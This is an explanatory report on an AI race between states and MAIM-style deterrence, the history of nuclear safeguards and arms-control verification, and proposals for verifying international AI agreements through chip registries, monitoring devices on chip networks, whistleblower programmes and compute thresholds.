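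A developer could also try to protect its data centres by putting them deep underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while leaving the data centres open to hackers and disloyal staff. It recommends that states agree not to try, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, although the largest one, Colossus 2, is in Memphis.

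Training a large model often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so a victim may mistake sabotage for an accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as an advantage, because an attack that nobody notices causes little diplomatic trouble. But an attack that looks like an accident cannot deter anyone from trying to train the model again. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown. Overt attacks would be a clearer warning but would carry a greater risk of war.

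MAIM also depends on nuclear deterrence being neither too strong nor too weak. If a superintelligence could not overcome a rival's nuclear arsenal, the rival could tolerate it more easily and would have less reason to risk a war by attacking. If the superintelligence could overcome that arsenal, the rival would have strong reason to attack, but the project's owner would still have nuclear weapons to deter it. A threat of covert sabotage is believable in both cases, but a threat to bomb data centres is believable mainly when a government is desperate, which is also when it is most likely to make a mistake.

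### Whether to race at all

Some people would rather win the AI race than deter rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is also a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union chose to catch up rather than accept the Baruch Plan.

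Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI no matter who wins. Deterrence can help with the first two because governments fear retaliation. It does not make an AI system safe once a government has decided to take the risk, and a race gives developers less time for safety research.

They oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence, as does *Superintelligence Strategy*. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The paper contrasts this limit with an AI race, in which officials might accept a chance of disaster above 10% if they thought the alternative was defeat.

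They disagree more about what to do. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt and nobody could check that others had stopped. Rendall and colleagues put more weight on cooperation and doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies do much of the work on AI and a government with a secret programme would not advertise it.

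In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the American build-up continued, and the Soviet Union responded with its own. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of an AI race could likewise push China into racing. Open preparations to sabotage Chinese data centres would give China another reason to believe it is in a race.

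Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff they describe to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade governments to open their AI projects to inspection. The Cuban missile crisis pushed the superpowers towards agreements, but slowly. They set up an emergency communications link in 1963 but did not agree to inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

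## How nuclear agreements are verified

The first plan for controlling the atomic bomb relied more on ownership than on inspection. In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out what to propose to the United Nations. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the committee's advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The advisers finished the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) in March.

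The advisers doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. This would make inspection easier, because any country caught enriching uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a monopoly.

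President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added enforcement on 14 June, calling for "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan went no further.

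The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle to agreement than the veto, which many accounts blame. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Soviet leaders would therefore have had to open their mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. Without it, the United States and its supporters, then a majority of UN members, could have outvoted Moscow on sanctions.

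Perhaps neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, which suggests that he would have rejected the plan even if it had kept the veto. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *Baruch Plan*, it is still debated whether the United States seriously expected its proposal to pass. But the plan also made rejection easy by asking the weaker side to take the greatest risk first.

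### The bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, requires far less of countries that already had the bomb. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from the countries that have it.

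That exchange began in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) lists Atoms for Peace with Baruch's plan and the 1968 treaty as one of the most important early attempts at control. The IAEA inspects plants but does not own them, and it reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. The treaty thus avoided international ownership and enforcement without a veto, the two ideas that would have taken most power away from governments.

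The treaty also suited the superpowers. Moscow particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting a bomb, and Washington feared that more nuclear powers would mean more ways for a war to start. Countries without the bomb had reasons to join too. A country had less to fear from a neighbour's secret programme if that neighbour also signed, and many American allies already had a promise of nuclear protection.

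In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, since many of its members never wanted a bomb, and it didn't stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which built theirs without joining. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but finds disarmament far more difficult to achieve. One reason is that inspectors can check whether Brazil is diverting uranium, but the treaty gives nobody a way to check whether the five nuclear-weapon states are negotiating disarmament in good faith.

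### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material. A government first declares to the agency what material it has and how each plant works. The agency divides a plant into areas and chooses points where the operator must measure what enters and leaves. Operators keep accounts of every batch.

Most reactors are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are harder to check because some material always sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. At these plants, inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, make their own measurements and send samples to a laboratory.

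Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras. An inspector seals a container and later checks that nobody has opened it or replaced the seal. Cameras record movements around places such as spent-fuel ponds. At Rokkasho, a Japanese plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, planners studied whether inspectors could use the operator's instruments. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes splitting an instrument's signal so that inspectors receive a copy, and checking that nobody has altered that copy.

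Environmental sampling can reveal work that a government has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely from a site. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites it visited in 2019 and 2020. The agency was still asking for an explanation in June 2025.

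Inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg) or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates how long a government with everything else ready would need to turn each material into bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's standard goals for detecting a loss.

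| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

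A government that diverted plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts for a bomb before inspectors were due to notice the loss.

### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out how much material is missing:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures 592 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity.

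That shortfall may only reflect measurement error. The IAEA expects an error of 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, a figure it set in the 1970s and still lists. For a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg error is a standard deviation, so in a year without any diversion the apparent loss or gain will exceed 80 kg about a third of the time. To limit false alarms to 5% of such years, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 times the error, or 132 kg. A diversion would have to be twice that size, 263 kg, to set off the alarm 95% of the time.

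| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Stealing enough plutonium for one bomb would barely change the chance of an alarm. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports a similar calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, who estimated that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was 246 kg of plutonium.

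If operators took stock more often, say monthly, the plant would handle about 667 kg between counts and the error would fall to less than 7 kg. But a thief could take a little each month, and a scale that always reads slightly too high would hide the same amount every time. Cameras and seals make theft harder, though it is hard to calculate by how much.

Some plants have had large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it powder stuck inside its equipment. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group publicised the problem, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement. At Sellafield in England, a leaking pipe spilled liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The accountants noticed the loss in March 2005, before the safety staff did but eight months after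 the leak began. Accounting can eventually reveal a loss on that scale, but it is too slow and imprecise to rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and North Korea

Accounting works only at plants that inspectors know about. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the agency had not been entitled to visit.

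The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A government that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

Accepting the protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of them also had the protocol, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those countries. In another 61, it could conclude this only for material that the government had declared. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections that year (IAEA, 2025).

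In North Korea, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found evidence of cheating. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when a sample was last purified. Tests on North Korean samples pointed to several operations over several years. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste from these operations. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

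A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994, but it collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA asked to see the waste sites. Governments had plenty of warning but could not agree on a response that would stop the programme, and they had nothing like the automatic punishment Baruch had wanted.

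### Satellites, test bans and missile factories

The five nuclear-weapon states face much lighter checks under the treaty. The IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities in those countries, under voluntary agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had to find other ways to verify limits on each other's arsenals.

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had said this would be enough. The United States wanted eight to ten, which Kennedy's negotiators reduced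 to seven in 1963, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The difference between three and seven inspections a year seems small, and neither number would have given much certainty. If 50 tremors a year had remained unexplained and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have given them a 6% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven visits a 14% chance. Better instruments would have helped more by reducing the number of suspicious tremors. But Kennedy needed the Senate's approval, and Khrushchev saw any inspection as an opening for spies. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, without any inspections. The two superpowers then carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

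A freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar limit succeeded in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to satellite surveillance, which had improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos without its help. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not detect, and both countries went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

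The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors on the ground because it banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, many of which moved on trucks and could avoid satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either.

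The final treaty allowed each country to inspect the other's listed bases and keep inspectors permanently outside one of its missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one that looked similar. Inspectors at the gate used a scanner that could distinguish the two without revealing the permitted missile's design. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

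New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their weapons, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year, including up to ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

Such spot checks can detect cheating without examining every missile. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and twenty would have an 88% chance. But New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty's limits lasted almost six more years. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its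 part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

### How much a country can afford to reveal

Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, explain why agreements like these are so unusual with a model of two states. One could secretly build weapons, and the other rewards it for not doing so. If the second state detects cheating, it ends the deal. The first state has no reason to cheat if

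δ[p + t(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − k.

In this simplified notation, p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and t is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined gain from keeping the deal, all of which could go towards rewarding compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if the deal simply collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ measures how much the next period matters compared with this one. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

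For example, let S be 10, G be 50, k be 1 and δ be roughly 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal holds when the chance of detection is at least 33%. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 88%. A country that can build a weapon quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they also show inspectors things that would help their own country in a war. Without this second effect, the two sides could always agree on enough inspections. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the least that one side needs to see is more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible.

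This trade-off helps explain the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan, since inspectors touring a closed country would have learned the location of targets that American bombers could not otherwise find. In 1951 the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it thought inspections were the only way to be sure that the Soviet Union complied. Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but opposed inspections of its army and air force because they would have shown how weak its defences were.

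Iraq after 1991 is the most disturbing example of a government obstructing inspections to protect itself. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and had placed spies in the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but a thorough search would have revealed how his guards protected him, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Recordings of his meetings show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime, which is stronger evidence of this fear than his public complaints. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

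Coe and Vaynman cannot measure the danger of inspection directly, so they judge it mostly by what officials said and wrote, which makes the danger hard to separate from politics. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. The arrival of a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, may have mattered as much as the better-designed inspections. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from political changes, such as new leadership, can make arms control possible.

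### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without a treaty limit for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what a new treaty should contain. Russia proposed keeping to the old limits for another year. The United States wanted talks that included China, which replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others.

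Talks on a replacement had still not started in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article from Russian state media (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). A statement like this does not limit any weapons or give inspectors anything to check.

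The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but the May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and this resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The next review is in 2031.

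Iran is the most urgent test of safeguards. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate before the bombing was about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

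The IAEA does not know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency cannot tell whether the plant contains nuclear material.

Iran refuses unlimited inspections while it faces military threats, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Its nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and an inspector's report on where the uranium is could show an attacker where to aim. But Iran would also refuse access if it were secretly preparing to build a bomb, so other governments cannot tell from the refusal alone which explanation is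 true. The IAEA (2025) offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns, but in November 2026 its inspectors were still waiting to return to the bombed sites.

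## What a verification regime for AI would have to count

The IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but it knows what to look for and roughly how much would make a bomb. For AI, no one has settled what to count or how much of it would be dangerous. Most proposals start with advanced chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas data and software are easy to copy and hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also argues that chips will stay important however AI methods change, since every model has to run on hardware.

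| Part of the system | Nuclear verification | Closest match in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Ordinary businesses use chips in huge numbers, and the number needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Facility | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres | The same building does permitted and forbidden work, and a developer can spread the work over several sites |
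| Forbidden act | Diverting material, or building or testing a bomb | Training a model above an agreed size, or releasing one without agreed tests | Governments have not agreed on a limit, and a computation leaves no residue |
| Inspector | The IAEA, or officials from the other side | None yet | A visitor cannot see what a chip is calculating |
| Sanction | A report to the UN Security Council, or the end of the treaty | None yet | The offender can copy the finished model before anyone responds |

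Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they do not stick to pipes and an inspector can read their serial numbers. If an operator had secretly removed 1% of the chips from a very large site, checking 300 positions at random would give a 95% chance of finding a gap. But past use of chips is harder to detect. An IAEA laboratory can find specks of uranium long after work with it has stopped, whereas a data centre that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has been answering customers' questions.

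Ankit Panda and James McKeon point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that writers on AI often fail to distinguish between two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check that rival states are keeping to agreed limits. AI proposals usually borrow from the IAEA, which may be the wrong model for the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both are nuclear-weapon states, which accept IAEA safeguards only voluntarily and at selected sites, and they might also resist a powerful inspectorate for AI. They might more easily accept something like the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

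### Declaring chips and training runs

A chip registry would resemble the IAEA's accounts. Manufacturers would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report when they installed, sold, moved or scrapped one. Inspectors would then compare the reports with what they found in the racks. Harack and colleagues think governments could each start by tracking chips and chipmaking equipment on their own, and combine their efforts later.

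The registry would start with gaps, because companies have already bought huge numbers of chips that were never registered. It would need records from Huawei as well as Nvidia. It would also have to deal with gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Leaving out weaker chips would make an agreement much easier to run, but some AI work would then fall outside it.

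A registry shows where chips are but not what their owners do with them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a possible agreement that would cover both. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National laws would make developers, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A technical body under both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

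Daley's agreement would let both countries keep training any models they liked, as long as they declared them. Each would get warning of the other's progress, which would achieve less than a limit on training but be easier to accept. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four jobs. Inspectors must confirm that a declared model came from the data and code its developer named. They must confirm that it meets the rules, which might require testing how much it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. They must account for all the computing time at known data centres, and they must make sure that nobody has a hidden one. Iraq's secret enrichment programme went undetected before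 1991 because the IAEA had no good way to find hidden nuclear sites.

### Watching the chips at work

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which use hardware. The layers would be largely independent, so a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another.

Some chips already have security features that can prove which software is running without revealing the data. Inspectors could use these to make a chip keep a log of its work for confidential checks. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to trust that chips from the other country log their work accurately and do nothing else. Harack and colleagues note that any technique for checking the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip would probably destroy the chip. New security features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

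Inspectors could instead put devices on the network connections between chips. Chips that are training a large model together exchange data constantly, and the devices can record it. Such a device can be far simpler than an AI chip, so an older factory could make it and both sides could examine it.

To protect secrets, the device would keep only a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data but lets a developer prove later that a file is the original. After the training run, the developer would send its code, data and model to a neutral data centre that both governments had helped build and guard. Computers there would check the files against the commitments and run the tests the agreement required. The inspectors would see the results, but neither government would see the other's files.

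Sensors that measure the chips' electricity use offer a cruder check. If a developer's declared work explained only 70% of the electricity its chips had used, inspectors would ask about the rest. They could also repeat samples of the declared work on chips they trusted, to see whether the results matched. A developer might still design code and data to pass this test while its chips did something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

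Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to check that the network devices are in place and that no unrecorded cable goes around them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that a visit reveals less. They also suggest research on data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that want to hide their computers from attack. Inspectors could check and monitor these containers even after the owner had moved them to a secret location.

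### Whistleblowers

The other three layers in the RAND paper are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. A whistleblower programme would give employees a confidential way to report violations of the agreement and a reason to do so. Baker and colleagues think this is ready to introduce because it has precedents and needs no new technology, but they are unsure how well it would work, which depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal they are.

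If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government that meant to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and that team could be smaller as AI became able to do more of the research. Employees who reported a run would also need protection from their own government, which is hard to provide from abroad.

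### How ready the measures were in 2025

| Measure | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features already in chips | Some are common, but a hostile supplier could undermine them | Could soon cover an important part of the world's AI compute |
| New features in chips | Owners might have to replace insecure chips | Several years, with no obvious way round the main obstacles |
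| Devices on the network | Could fit existing chips, but a cheat could probably get round them without much more research | Perhaps only months to build and install, though cost and difficulty at scale are unknown |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, with unclear effect | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone |

The two studies seem to disagree about network devices mostly because they answer different questions. A team might take a few months to build a device that records traffic, then years to find out whether a determined state could fool it. The studies' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

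Harack and colleagues also rated whole agreements. They thought that in mid-2025 states could already verify a joint project to which each contributed resources. States could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The same effort would improve the prospects for verifying limits on AI weapons only from "very limited" to "limited", because armed forces would be reluctant to let a rival examine their weapons.

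Five years of serious effort is a large assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise assumes strong support from the main decision-makers. It adds that the United States might not need an agreement if it could keep its lead through export controls and very tight security around its models. That alternative looks doubtful now that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind.

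### A threshold that goes out of date

Most proposals for declaring training runs define a large run by its number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. An Nvidia H100 chip can do almost 10^15 a second in theory, and about 4×10^14 when training a large model with typical efficiency. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds).

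One chip does about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run at a threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. If Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, it could finish the run in 36 days. Colossus 2 is about fourteen times as large and could finish in under three days if all its chips worked on the run at the same efficiency.

Suppose better methods triple training efficiency every year, so that a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the computation it needed the year before.

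| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

After two years, a developer could use a ninth of the computation to build a model as capable as the one that first worried governments, and would not have to declare it. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, by the fourth year they would be monitoring runs on 360 chips, which many more organisations could afford. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for thousands of chips working for months. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips further. The IAEA does not have this problem with plutonium, because better engineering has not cut the amount needed for a bomb by two-thirds every year.

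A fixed threshold would still warn governments of the newest models, though older abilities would spread undetected. Developers spend more on their biggest runs each year, so those runs would stay above the threshold, and new abilities are most likely to appear in them first. Daley defends training compute on these grounds, as a near-term warning sign. But he notes that a model can also gain abilities by doing more computation for each answer, with no new training run to declare.

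Better efficiency would also make registry errors more serious. If a country had a million chips and 1% were missing from its registry, those 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. Two years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 32 days.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium within a month. In that time, a site like Colossus 2 could finish the training run ten times. Daley therefore wants data centres to report during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

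### Why better monitoring might not bring a deal closer

One of the three warnings Daley draws from nuclear history builds on Coe and Vaynman's argument that the access inspectors need can also expose a country's weaknesses. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite without learning much else. But a fermenter might hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and to find out, they have to look inside a business that has legitimate secrets. Daley places data centres between the two. They are easy to spot, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers and spies, and its records could show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power.

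Better monitoring can also make spying easier. AI could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power use to work out when a developer will finish its next model. It could also reanalyse old reports years later. A government that foresees this will hand over less data.

Daley also warns that politicians, rather than engineers, decide how much verification is enough. During the test ban talks, scientists knew that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban treated any chance of a hidden test as reason enough to reject it, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not settle how much risk to accept.

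Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He would slow the cycle by letting the country under inspection check exactly what data left its sites, and by having a trusted panel test possible ways of cheating before anyone uses them as an argument against a treaty. He admits both remedies are partial.

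*We need AI treaties*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, is more hopeful about technology. It argues that the biggest obstacle to nuclear agreements was the lack of tools to check them, and that AI is in the same position. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles were political. The history partly supports both views. Better satellites helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible, but New START inspections did not resume after 2020 even though working procedures existed. Technology seems to limit which agreements governments can check, but whether they sign and keep them seems to depend on politics.

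### Preparing early

Political opportunities can come and go quickly, so Panda and McKeon advise specialists to do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. In 1990, the United States ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which it had signed in 1974. Panda and McKeon also propose an exchange between experts on nuclear and AI verification.

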